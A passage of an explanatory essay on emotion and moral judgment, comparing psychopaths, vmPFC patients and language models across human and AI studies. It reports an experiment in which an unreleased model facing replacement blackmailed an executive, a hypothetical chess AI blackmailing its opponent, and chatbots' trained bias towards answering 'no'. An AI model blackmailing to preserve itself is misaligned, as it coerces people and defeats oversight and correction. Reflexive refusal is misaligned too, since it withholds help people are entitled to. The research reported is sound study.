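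Nina Strohminger and her colleagues found in 2011 that amusement made people more permissive, while elevation, the warm feeling from stories about great kindness, made them less so. Both feelings are pleasant, so a good mood isn't the whole explanation either. Perhaps elevation reminds people of their moral ideals, or perhaps people who have just laughed don't take a story about a runaway trolley very seriously. In the second case, amusement would change the verdict without specifically affecting horror.

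Researchers have also tested this with drugs, and the results are equally puzzling. Molly Crockett and her colleagues reported in 2010 that citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin levels, made people less willing to accept harming one person to save others. Sylvia Terbeck's team found that propranolol, which dampens the body's response to stress, also made people less willing to approve of harmful sacrifices. If bodily arousal were what holds people back, the drug should have had the opposite effect. Either bodily arousal isn't the part of emotion that matters here, or propranolol also changed something else, such as how people weigh risks.

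Emotion probably influences some moral verdicts, particularly when there are serious reasons on both sides. It is much less likely that emotion produces every verdict. Patients with vmPFC damage have weak emotions but judge plain wrongs as other people do. If emotion produced every verdict, their weak emotions would have to produce these ones as reliably as normal emotions do.

### Do people need emotion to learn morality?

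Roskies rejects internalism, but she thinks people need the vmPFC to acquire moral concepts, though not to keep or use them. She compares this to memory. A patient with a damaged hippocampus has trouble forming new memories, but we don't doubt that he knows who he is. Similarly, an adult with vmPFC damage can keep the moral beliefs he had before the injury, although they no longer reach the parts of the brain that would motivate him.

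Roskies overstates the effect of early damage when she says that it *prevents* people from learning moral concepts. The patients in the 2014 study of early damage seem to have learned a good deal of morality, although they gave too little weight to other people's interests.

Blair's theory attributes such a gap to not being upset by other people's distress. Larsen doubts that negative emotions have this special role. People often hold back because of something they want, as when someone gives up meat because she cares about the environment. Fear can also lead people to do wrong, as when a boy joins in bullying to avoid becoming the next victim. A child with little fear or guilt could therefore learn to behave well through affection and pride. This is a fair criticism of a theory in which children learn morality only through negative emotions. But affection and pride are emotions too, so it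 doesn't count against the general claim that people need emotion to learn moral judgment.

Nichols gives emotion a less direct role. He thinks feelings support our moral rules and also affect which rules survive. He compared the rules in Erasmus's sixteenth-century book of manners for boys with modern etiquette, and found that rules against disgusting behaviour, such as wiping one's nose on one's clothes, had lasted better than rules that had nothing to do with disgust.

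If something similar is true of rules against harm, societies may have needed emotion to develop and keep the morality that children now learn, even if a particular child could learn it without much feeling. She could pick up the rule against hitting from parents and teachers who feel strongly about it. A psychopath's ordinary moral judgments might then depend on other people's emotions rather than his own. None of the studies of patients can test this, because every patient grew up among people with normal emotions.

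Heidi Maibom argues that psychopaths lack reason, not just feeling. She starts from Kant's test of whether a person could will that everybody act as she plans to. A man who breaks promises whenever it suits him should notice a conflict, because he relies on other people to keep theirs. To notice it, he has to keep his aims in mind and see what they require, which psychopaths do badly even when only their own interests are at stake.

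A 1987 experiment by Joseph Newman and two colleagues illustrates the problem. Prisoners played a card game for money in which the chance of winning fell steadily. Psychopaths played longer than other prisoners and lost more. But when the researchers made everyone wait five seconds after each card and look at their results so far, the psychopaths stopped at about the same point as the others. It seems they could learn from losing but didn't pause to do so.

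None of this shows that bad reasoning explains psychopaths' moral failings. Many children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder also keep repeating an action after it stops being rewarded, and most of them feel sorry when they hurt somebody. If poor practical reasoning were enough to make a person callous, far more people should be callous. Maibom could answer that psychopaths' reasoning is worse or fails in a different way, but researchers would have to compare the groups directly to show this.

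The two explanations are also difficult to separate in principle. To learn from making his sister cry, a child has to notice her tears, connect them with what he did, and mind. If he is absorbed in the toy he took from her, he won't notice, and if he doesn't mind, he has little reason to notice next time. After ten years of this, no test could easily show which problem came first. Researchers would have to measure both problems, starting when children are very young.

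### How the claims compare

Motivational internalism has its own row in the table because it could be true even if emotion isn't part of moral judgment.

| Claim | What it predicts | Evidence for | Evidence against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutive: moral judgment consists at least partly of emotion or a disposition to feel it | Nobody without the disposition sincerely judges an act wrong | Psychopaths' weaker automatic reactions to words for moral wrongs | Mostly ordinary verdicts from people with weak emotions, though a weak disposition may be enough | Unrefuted, but close to untestable in Prinz's version |
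| Motivational internalism: a sincere moral judgment always motivates | Nobody sincerely judges an act wrong and feels no pull against doing it | Adults with vmPFC damage rarely steal or become violent | Psychopaths who call their own crimes wrong | Open, because nobody has measured the motivation directly |
| Causal, strong version: emotion helps produce every verdict | A severe loss of emotion changes verdicts of every kind | Little | vmPFC patients' ordinary verdicts on plain wrongs | Probably false |
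| Causal, weak version: emotion influences some verdicts | A loss of emotion changes some verdicts and not others | vmPFC patients' answers to high-conflict dilemmas and failed murders | Failed replications of the disgust experiments, and the propranolol result | Probably true |
| Developmental: people need emotion to learn to make moral judgments | Early loss of emotion does more harm than late loss | More selfish answers after damage in childhood | Largely normal answers to other moral scenarios, and possible faults in practical reasoning | Plausible for learning to give other people's interests their due, unproven for moral judgment as a whole |

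## Do language models' moral verdicts show the marks of an affective deficit?

A language model is a program trained to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people with ordinary emotions. Companies then train it further to behave like a helpful assistant. If it feels nothing, as many researchers assume, its emotional deficit is greater than any patient's, so we might expect its moral verdicts to go wrong in the same ways as patients' verdicts, but more severely.

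Research on people suggests four things to look for.

| Possible mark of an affective deficit | Who showed it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Treating moral wrongs and breaches of convention alike | Six of Blair's ten psychopaths | Weak, since most later studies found no general inability |
| Approving of more sacrifices | Patients with vmPFC damage and, slightly, people with psychopathic traits | Fairly good for the patients |
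| Giving intentions too little weight | Patients with vmPFC damage, when judging failed murders | One study of nine patients |
| Approving of selfish wrongs | People with vmPFC damage from childhood | One study of eight patients |

Even in people, these marks are poor signs of weak emotion, because most people with affective deficits give ordinary verdicts on most questions. A model could show one for reasons unrelated to emotion, or show none and still feel nothing.

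### Morals, manners and raffles

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked inside 14 fairly small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by a few words. One moral pair contrasts comforting a crying child with mocking her. Other pairs concern manners (greeting or avoiding the host at a party), prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip), taste, or the use of evidence. Five annotators who didn't know the expected results rated the pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 that at least four annotators read as intended.

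To test whether the models could tell these standards apart, the researchers showed each model five example sentences and then had it complete a phrase such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is a matter of". The most probable of the five standards matched the annotators' choice on 81 to 92% of the prompts, depending on the model, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

The team also searched for the components that produce the verdicts. Models contain many attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers ran a model on the phrase about mocking the child, but replaced one head's output with the output it had produced for the phrase about comforting her. They then measured how far the answer moved from "wrong" towards "right".

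An earlier search of this kind picked out ten attention heads in each model that seemed specifically moral. On the new pairs, these heads contributed just as much to verdicts about manners, prudence, taste and evidence as to moral ones. When the prompt included the word "morally", the ratio of the two contributions was 1.00 (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Blocking the ten heads reduced the typical model's preference for the better phrase by 23% for moral pairs and by 28% for the others.

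So the models contain the information that mocking a child is a matter of morals and snubbing a host a matter of manners, but they produce "bad" in both cases with largely the same components. The category information has only a small effect on the verdict. When the researchers removed it from eight of the models, the preference for the better moral phrase weakened by 2 to 11% in seven of them. When the prompt didn't contain the word "morally", the ten heads contributed as much to phrases about winning or losing a raffle, where nobody has done anything right or wrong.

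This resembles Blair's findings on psychopaths only superficially, because Liga and colleagues didn't test whether permission would make an act acceptable. A model could use the same heads to classify both hitting someone and wearing pyjamas to school as wrong, and still answer that the teacher's permission excuses only the pyjamas. Such overlap may also be normal in people. Sackris thinks the human brain has no special system for moral judgment either.

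The high matching scores don't prove moral understanding, though, because someone who had only noticed which acts people classify under "morality" could do well on the labelling task. Levy suspected that the intelligent psychopaths in the forced-choice study had done this.

### Doing nothing, and answering "no"

Patients with vmPFC damage approve of sacrifices unusually often, but several popular language models from around 2024 usually endorsed inaction in moral dilemmas, and did so more strongly than people. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found this in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, which compared the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas.

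Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, identifies the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, and adds that they favoured inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule. If they had something like a horror of hurting people, they should favour inaction mainly when acting means hurting somebody. In CNI model terms, the pattern looks more like a preference for inaction than sensitivity to norms.

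Unlike people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. Answering "no" to "Do you leave the meeting to go and help?" means staying on the call. Answering "no" when asked whether you stay means leaving it, so anyone who answers "no" to both questions has no settled view about what to do.

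A missing emotion can't easily explain either bias. Dolan reports that the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had strong biases towards inaction and towards "no". The version without that extra training did not, nor did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. Presumably none of the three feels anything, so the difference must come from the training. Cheung and colleagues more cautiously suggest the same cause. Rewarding a chatbot for refusing dangerous requests might well teach it to answer "no" too often.

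*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that covers more models, with 218 scenarios in two versions each. In one scenario, a friend can end an injured deer's suffering by killing it. In the first version, the question is whether you will have your friend do it. In the second, he is about to do it, and the question is whether you will stop him. Answering "no" both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second.

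| Model | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

Two of these models reached the same outcome less than half the time, so they were less consistent than random answers would be. Within each family, the larger model was less biased towards "no". Gemini 2.0 Flash had the opposite bias, so a lack of feelings doesn't by itself make a program prefer inaction when it answers moral questions.

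These percentages probably exaggerate the problem. Lee and colleagues kept scenarios that divide moral theories, and the models answered "no" both times in 30% of those on average, compared with 17% in a random sample of all valid scenarios. The test also can't separate Cheung's two biases, because "no" always means doing nothing. A model that simply tended to answer "no" would look as if it preferred inaction.

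### Do models count lives?

In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (January 2026), Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues reported how ChatGPT 4.0 and Claude Sonnet answered 12 scenarios that researchers had earlier given to 1,675 Iranians. Both models gave "utilitarian" answers to some scenarios and "deontological" answers to others, so neither decided only by the number of lives saved. The models sometimes declined to answer on the ground that an AI has no personal feelings, and the team then told them to choose anyway.

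Four of the scenarios are about a hospital director whose son is seriously ill with COVID-19, and they vary in the same way as the four versions of a CNI story. In two, the director can take his son off a ventilator to help five other patients, who will otherwise die in one version and have painful lung inflammation in the other. In the other two, he can save his son by moving him to another hospital, where the virus may infect nurses, fatally in only one version. With enough stories like these, researchers could estimate a model's C, N and I scores, but Barabadi's team classified the answers only as utilitarian or deontological.

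Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, studied the reasons models give. They wrote 640 stories in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the car can save only one of two groups. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into 16 types. Half were consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, and half were deontological, such as treating everyone equally.

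Models that reasoned before choosing gave mostly deontological reasons, while those that chose first and explained afterwards gave more consequentialist ones. On Greene's theory, deliberate reasoning favours the greater good, so we would expect the reverse if writing out reasons affected models the way deliberation is supposed to affect people.

However, some of the labels are debatable. The researchers count saving the vulnerable as deontological, but someone might save a child because she has the most to lose. The stories also involve choosing whom to save, without having to push anyone off a bridge, so they hardly test aversion to hurting people.

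Newer models differ widely between companies. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, Anthropic's Claude models from version 4.5 onwards were the most deontological in one benchmark, and xAI's Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist of the leading models. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would violate a deontological principle, while Grok carried out requests that other models refused. If neither system feels anything, a lack of feeling can't explain the gap between them. The companies' choices are a more likely explanation, since Anthropic's published principles for Claude require more honesty than ordinary human ethics does.

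### Selfishness and intentions

The models in Cheung's study gave more altruistic answers than people did to problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought. But a model doesn't need water and gives up nothing by answering altruistically, whereas the Iowa patients with early damage could at least imagine gaining something from a padded résumé. The models' makers have probably also rewarded altruistic answers.

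Barabadi's scenarios include a lost wallet and a false résumé, which are much closer to the questions the Iowa patients answered. But calling the answers utilitarian or deontological is not very helpful, for the reason Kahane and Shackel gave about Koenigs's scenarios.

How models treat intentions is harder to assess. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected stories from 24 cognitive science papers for *MoCa* and noted which factors each one varied, such as whether a harm was avoidable. Newer models agreed with people more often overall, but weighted the factors quite differently from people. A model can agree with people on most cases for different reasons. For example, one that looked only at outcomes would agree with ordinary people about successful murders and harmless acts, but would misjudge accidents and failed attempts.

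### Harmless taboos

Jonathan Haidt's story about eating donated human flesh is one of several tests for "moral dumbfounding", in which people condemn an act but can't explain what is wrong with it. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* gave stories about harmless but taboo acts to GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5. The models condemned the acts slightly less than people do and were less supportive of preventing them. How wrong a model called an act depended on how bothersome, not how harmful, it judged the act to be.

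Of these results, this one comes closest to a predicted mark of weak emotion, because Larsen expected people with dulled feelings to be less keen to outlaw wrongs. But the difference was small, and companies also train chatbots not to lecture users, which could easily make the chatbots a little more lenient.

The link between "bothersome" and "wrong" isn't evidence of feeling either. In human writing, people often condemn the acts that disgust them, so a model could learn to rate the same acts as both bothersome and wrong without being bothered by anything.

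When GPT-5 carried out tasks for a user as an agent, it condemned the taboo acts but often helped with them. It always refused in a comparison case where the user stated a malicious purpose, so it did respond to at least one kind of bad intention. The paper treats the help with taboo acts as a gap between judgment and action. That may be too harsh, because plenty of people would be revolted that a neighbour wanted to cook his dead dog but would still tell him how to do it, since the dog was his.

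Emotional language also affects models' verdicts. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven models and found that induced positive emotions made them judge acts more acceptable, while negative emotions made them judge acts less acceptable. The effect reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no verdicts, and more capable models shifted less. There is much weaker evidence that a passing feeling of disgust changes people's verdicts. Models may therefore fit Haidt's theory more closely than people do, even though they probably feel nothing, perhaps because angry writing usually contains harsh judgments.

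### Can models reason about morality?

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) defend the models against a pessimistic result from a benchmark called MoReBench. Philosophers wrote scoring guides listing what a good discussion of each dilemma should mention, and models' free answers met only about 60 to 75% of the requirements. Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison was unfair because the philosophers had listed considerations while the models had written advice. They asked the models to write scoring guides for 100 of the dilemmas too, and measured how much of the philosophers' guides these covered. The table shows results for five of the seven models they tested.

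| Model | Coverage by the model's own guide | Score of its free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are much better at moral reasoning than earlier work suggested. They found that 44% of the philosophers' guides broke the benchmark's rule about generality, and that rewriting those guides raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

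Their criticism of the benchmark is convincing, but the coverage scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, so either listing moral considerations is easy or the automated judge that compared the guides was too lenient. The free answers separate strong models from weak ones much better, perhaps because the model has to decide which considerations matter most. Zhu and Lazar accept that the two tasks measure different things.

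Good moral reasoning wouldn't rule out an affective deficit. EVR, the man whose life fell apart after his tumour surgery, did well in a moral interview. If a model can list everything a philosopher would mention, it shows an ability that EVR still had after the surgery, which tells us little about whether the model has what he lost.

### Why human-like verdicts are weak evidence

Models also judge the switch and footbridge cases differently, as people do. *A moral Turing test* reports this pattern in two old versions of GPT-3.5, using Greene's scenarios. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) finds it in later models and argues that they must have learned it from how people write about such cases, since they have no bodily aversion to pushing anyone. Safety training may have reinforced the pattern.

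That seems right, so the pattern isn't evidence that a model has anything like horror. It also doesn't show that horror is unimportant in people, since the people who wrote the training text may have condemned the push because it horrified them. On Nichols's theory, a psychopath can inherit ordinary rules from people who feel strongly about them, and a language model may be the most extreme case of this.

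A little arithmetic shows why familiar cases can't settle much. Suppose we can't decide whether a model works out what is wrong with an act or only repeats what people usually say about it. If both kinds of model would condemn the push 90% of the time, seeing it condemned leaves the odds exactly where they were:

new odds = old odds × (0.9 ÷ 0.9)

The first kind of model would get an unfamiliar case right 90% of the time, and the second only 50%. A correct answer therefore multiplies the odds that a model is the first kind by 1.8, and correct answers to ten unrelated cases multiply them by about 357. The figures are made up, and real models probably fall somewhere between the two kinds, but unfamiliar cases are clearly much stronger evidence than familiar ones.

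Most researchers have not used such cases. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025. All but one judged models by their verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference standard, such as human volunteers' answers. Sixty-six papers used fixed test cases, so later models may have been trained on them.

Changing the details of a case makes it harder for a model to answer by repetition. A morally irrelevant change should leave the verdict the same. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change the answers, and they rejected earlier conclusions about models' moral views for this reason. van Nuenen (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, analysed 129,156 judgments by GPT-4.1, Claude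 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. For 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after trivial changes but flipped when the narrator changed. Some of those flips may be sensible, since people leave things out when they describe their own quarrels. None of this looks like a mark of weak emotion, because patients with vmPFC damage aren't known to change their verdicts when the options are relabelled.

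Researchers can also test a model without telling it that it faces a moral question. For example, a model could be given a week of emails from a care home and asked to draw up next week's rota. In one email, a nurse mentions that a resident who complains too much has stopped getting her painkillers. The request contains no moral question that the model could answer by repeating a familiar verdict. Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper in which models had to pick out the morally relevant details from raw information.

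To look for the marks of an affective deficit in particular, researchers could rewrite the failed-murder stories in unfamiliar settings. For example, a technician might try to switch off a stranger's pacemaker but pick a disconnected test device by mistake. Changing only her belief, and then only the outcome, would show how much weight a model gives to each. If the model was as lenient about failed attempts as the nine vmPFC patients were, and stayed lenient when the wording changed, the resemblance would be worth explaining. To help find the cause, researchers could then run the same stories on a version without the chatbot training. If only the chatbot was lenient, a lack of feeling couldn't be the reason.

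## Is an AI without feelings comparable to a psychopath or a brain-damaged patient?

Journalists often call AI systems psychopaths. Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, finds two similarities between AI systems and psychopaths. Both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, and both are instrumentally rational, meaning they are good at finding ways to reach their goals. She quotes Jack Henry Abbott, a convicted criminal diagnosed with psychopathy, who wrote that he knew a whole range of emotions only from words, reading and his own imagination. A language model that felt nothing would also know these emotions mainly from words.

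Nerantzi compares one kind of AI with one kind of psychopath. The AIs are agents that pursue whatever goal people give them as effectively as possible. The psychopaths are "subclinical" ones, who are callous and manipulative but not impulsive or violent, and who may have successful careers in finance. She also accepts that the two lack moral emotions for different reasons. Psychopaths are conscious humans with impaired emotions, whereas there isn't enough evidence that any AI is conscious.

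Even this limited comparison has a weak point in her evidence that psychopaths don't understand morality. Some of the main evidence comes from Blair's 1995 study, whose participants were not much like the successful calculators she has in mind. She also says that psychopaths treat all wrongs as mere breaches of convention, but Blair found the reverse, and later studies found only small differences. Psychopaths may have weak moral emotions, but that doesn't show that they can't make moral judgments.

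### Should we hold either of them responsible?

Nerantzi uses the comparison to test whether people are consistent about responsibility. Criminal law generally holds psychopaths responsible because they know what they are doing and can choose otherwise. Most writers on AI deny that an AI can be responsible, partly because it has no moral emotions. She argues that if this is a good reason to excuse a machine, it is also a reason to excuse a psychopath, and perhaps to widen the insanity defence. Anyone who still holds psychopaths responsible needs a further reason to excuse machines.

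This is a fair challenge to anyone who relies on moral emotions alone. But we can also excuse a machine because it didn't choose its goals or because punishment wouldn't make it suffer, and neither reason applies to psychopaths. Nerantzi cites a study linking callousness to higher pain tolerance, and suggests this is a reason to ask what punishment means to a psychopath. However, someone who tolerates pain well can still hate being in prison.

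She accepts that other differences between the two could justify treating them differently. She thinks the comparison mainly reveals what people believe criminal law is for. People who want a conviction to reflect whether the offender is truly to blame will care about what goes on inside the offender, while those who see the law as a tool for social cooperation may be satisfied if the offender, even a machine, can follow rules.

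### Can an agent understand harm without feeling pain?

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh raised a similar worry in *Moral appearances* (2010). He thought that robots without emotions could at most follow rules, and that such "psychopathic" robots would be dangerous. The label is odd, because psychopaths are better known for breaking rules. And language models learn from examples, including examples of people making exceptions, rather than working from a programmed list of moral rules.

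Coeckelbergh suggested that we might instead build robots that learn to appear emotional and moral. He thought this was less troubling than it sounds, because people also rely on appearances in dealing with each other. They do, but a charming psychopath can also look sorry. We believe a friend's apology partly because of how she behaves afterwards, and a robot would also have to earn our trust through its later behavior.

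In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) imagines creatures that act exactly as we do but feel nothing. She argues that they wouldn't be moral agents, because nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt pain. A robot might offer to carry somebody's heavy shopping, but Véliz says it has no idea what aching arms feel like, so the person's struggle is only an instruction to it and not a reason. Its "values" would be items on a list, perhaps with numbers attached.

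If Véliz is right, AI lacks more than any psychopath does, since psychopaths know what pain feels like. But taken strictly, her argument would require people to have felt a particular kind of pain before they could see that causing it is wrong. A woman who has never had a migraine can see that it would be wrong to give a colleague one. Véliz could answer that the woman has had other pains and can imagine a worse one, while a machine has no experience of pain to draw on.

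Véliz's claim that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it reasons fits language models less well. If a user points out that a joke would humiliate somebody, a model may well change its advice. Véliz could reply that the humiliation still doesn't matter to the model, but then her claim would no longer be about how machines behave, and no test of their verdicts could support or refute it.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, defends the opposite view. She asks us to imagine a team building a robot that can have any ability except consciousness, and argues that it could still be a moral agent. It would need to act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality, and she thinks none of these requires felt experience. For example, believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, and neither does wanting a marker to write on a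 whiteboard.

The marker example is less convincing than the Switzerland one. A teacher wants the marker because she wants to share what she knows, and she may want that because she enjoys it or cares about her students. Semler replies that the teacher doesn't have to feel fulfilled when she reaches for the marker. That seems right about a single moment, but it doesn't show that somebody who never felt anything would have a reason to teach.

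Semler doesn't claim that current AI systems qualify. She thinks having moral concepts requires at least the ability to distinguish moral from conventional norms and to use the concepts in sophisticated ways, as people do. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, are more sceptical. They say that if moral competence requires motivation and concern for others, current language models don't have it. They also point out that it is hard to tell a model's reasoning from repetition, which they call the "facsimile problem".

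Semler defends agents without consciousness, which isn't quite the same as defending agents without emotion, because a robot might have internal states that serve some of the functions of fear or guilt without feeling anything.

### Which human case comes closest?

The table compares an imaginary AI that has no feelings at all with the people from the earlier studies.

| | What is missing or reduced | Was it ever present? | How were norms learned? | What drives conduct? |
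|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without feelings | All feeling | No | From text by people with feelings, then from further training | Its training and the goals people give it |
| Psychopath | Some guilt, fear and concern for others | Perhaps only weakly | From other people, with a weaker response to their distress | Desires of his own, such as money or status |
| Patient injured as an adult | Much guilt, embarrassment and empathy | Yes, until the injury | In the ordinary way | Desires of his own, often badly managed |
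| Patient injured in infancy | Normal learning from reward and punishment, and stable emotions | Only briefly | From other people, but with little effect from punishment | Immediate desires and changing moods |
| Autistic person | Often, ease in reading other people | Differences begin early in life | From other people, often with more reliance on explicit rules | Desires of her own, often including a strong wish to do right |

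The psychopath differs from an AI without feelings mainly because he wants things for himself. He may enjoy money, get bored and lose his temper. When he cheats a widow out of her savings, he does it because he wants the money and doesn't care enough about her. The AI wouldn't care about her either, but it wouldn't want her money.

An AI without feelings could still do the same harm as a psychopath if somebody gave it the wrong goal. Nerantzi mentions that an AI whose only goal was to win at chess might blackmail its opponent. The comparison with psychopaths is therefore better as a warning about what an AI might do than as an account of how it judges. The comparison also wrongly suggests that the threat of punishment would restrain the AI. A psychopath may behave well to stay out of prison, but an AI without feelings would not fear punishment.

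The adult patient and the AI both have norms that grew out of emotions they don't now feel. The patient's norms come partly from emotions he used to have, while the AI's come from other people's emotions. But the patient can remember feeling guilty, and the AI has never felt guilt.

Losing emotions also seems to impair people in a way that never having had them doesn't impair a machine. Nerantzi describes Elliot, a patient of Damasio's who struggled with trivial decisions, such as choosing a date for a doctor's appointment, after a brain tumour and surgery. Damasio thought Elliot could no longer give different options different values. A simple program can choose an appointment instantly because somebody has given it another way to rank the options. So we can't use evidence from people who have lost their emotions to predict how a machine without any will judge.

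A language model differs even from a patient injured in infancy, who might seem a closer match because he or she had little chance to learn morality through normal emotions. The girl in the 1999 study hardly responded to punishment, whereas companies often have great success using rewards during training to change how a language model behaves. Her injury disrupted a kind of learning that, in a purely functional sense, works well in the model.

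Autistic people are the worst match for an AI without feelings, even though Grandin's method of predicting behaviour from remembered examples sounds a little like machine learning. Many autistic people care deeply about others but have trouble working out what those people feel, whereas language models seem to have the opposite profile. According to *Outraged AI* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), models have outperformed people on some standard tests of emotional intelligence. If models feel nothing, they combine good cognitive empathy with no affective empathy, which is closer to the traditional, exaggerated picture of the psychopath.

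### Do language models really have no emotions?

Most experts doubt that current AI systems feel anything. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which about 3% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems were conscious, and 82% rejected or leaned against it. In a later survey, AI researchers' median estimate was a 1% chance that an AI with subjective experience existed in 2024, a 25% chance that one would exist by 2034, and a 70% chance by 2100.

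In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Ethics*, Novelli proposes treating an AI's behaviour as evidence of whether it feels anything, and applies this approach to psychopathy. Moral verdicts would be poor evidence, though, because they would rarely identify a psychopath.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models. They had it write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then fed the stories back in and recorded its internal activity. To find the pattern for fear, for example, they averaged the activity over the stories about fear and subtracted the average across all the emotions.

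These patterns responded to what a message meant, not just its wording. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger as the dose rose to a dangerous level, although little else in the message changed. The "angry" pattern became active when a user wanted help keeping young, poorer customers engaged because those customers spent a lot.

The team then strengthened or weakened the patterns artificially, a technique called steering. They had the model choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity a score like a chess player's rating. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, if the model had chosen an activity over an alternative half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the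 time with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes one test in which the model plays an email assistant. The assistant finds out that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of cases. Strengthening the model's internal representation of "desperate" raised this rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it.

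Weakening "nervous" also led to more blackmail. This looks a little like an affective deficit, because the model became readier to do harm when something like hesitation was reduced. But increasing desperation had the same effect. Moderate anger also led to more blackmail, while strong anger led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten him with. A model can evidently behave badly with too much of a functional emotion (an internal state that influences behaviour somewhat as an emotion would, whether or not it is felt) as well as with too little.

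The researchers don't claim that the model feels anything. They point out that the same method could find patterns for hunger or physical soreness, so a pattern for fear is not evidence of fear. The patterns mostly concern the words the model is currently processing, including words about a user's or a fictional character's emotions. The team found no lasting state like a mood, although the model can reactivate a pattern by referring back to earlier text.

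Steering shows what these patterns can do when researchers manipulate them, but not how much they matter in ordinary use. These experiments also measured what the model preferred and did, not whether it called acts right or wrong. Still, they challenge the assumption that language models have no affect. The models may well feel nothing, but at least one has internal states that serve some of the functions of emotions. People who compare AI to psychopaths usually treat whether a model feels anything and whether it has such states as the same question.

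### Reacting to other people's emotions, and reporting one's own

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* added emotions to the narrators' stories, as in "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy". This reversed up to 20% of the models' verdicts in some cases, but it isn't evidence that models have emotions, because the study didn't try to put the models in a mood.

A narrator's feelings can be relevant to how we judge her. The models were more lenient when the narrator felt remorse and stricter when she felt relief, which is sensible if remorse suggests she regrets what she did. But the reversals are harder to defend. They come from sets of four similar claims, two of them reasonable and two not. In one set, a woman expects her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is her birthday, it is their anniversary, his brother has died, or she cheated on him. All four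 versions mention the same emotion, so the emotion shouldn't make the unreasonable claims look better than the reasonable ones.

The 20% figure is also the worst case, from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reading about negative emotions. For GPT-5.1, the figure was 3 or 4%. The researchers conclude that people don't show the same bias, but they asked only four people. Negative emotions made one of them harsher by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale and another more lenient by 0.85.

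In a study by Wu and colleagues, players watched somebody divide 30 points with another person, and could wipe out the divider's share by giving up between zero and nine of their own ten points. The researchers compared 1,159 people with 4,068 "agents", which were four models playing under many different descriptions. The models punished more often than people did, and their punishment rate fell less as punishing required more points. They punished a 16 to 14 split about as often as a 20 to 10 split.

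Asking players to rate their feelings during the game made both people and models punish more. Wu and colleagues call this the first causal evidence that emotion guides language models' moral decisions. A simpler explanation is that the rating becomes part of the text the model is working from, so a very negative rating makes punishment more likely even if it doesn't describe any internal state. A better test would be to check whether the patterns that Sofroniew and colleagues found appear while a model plays the game.

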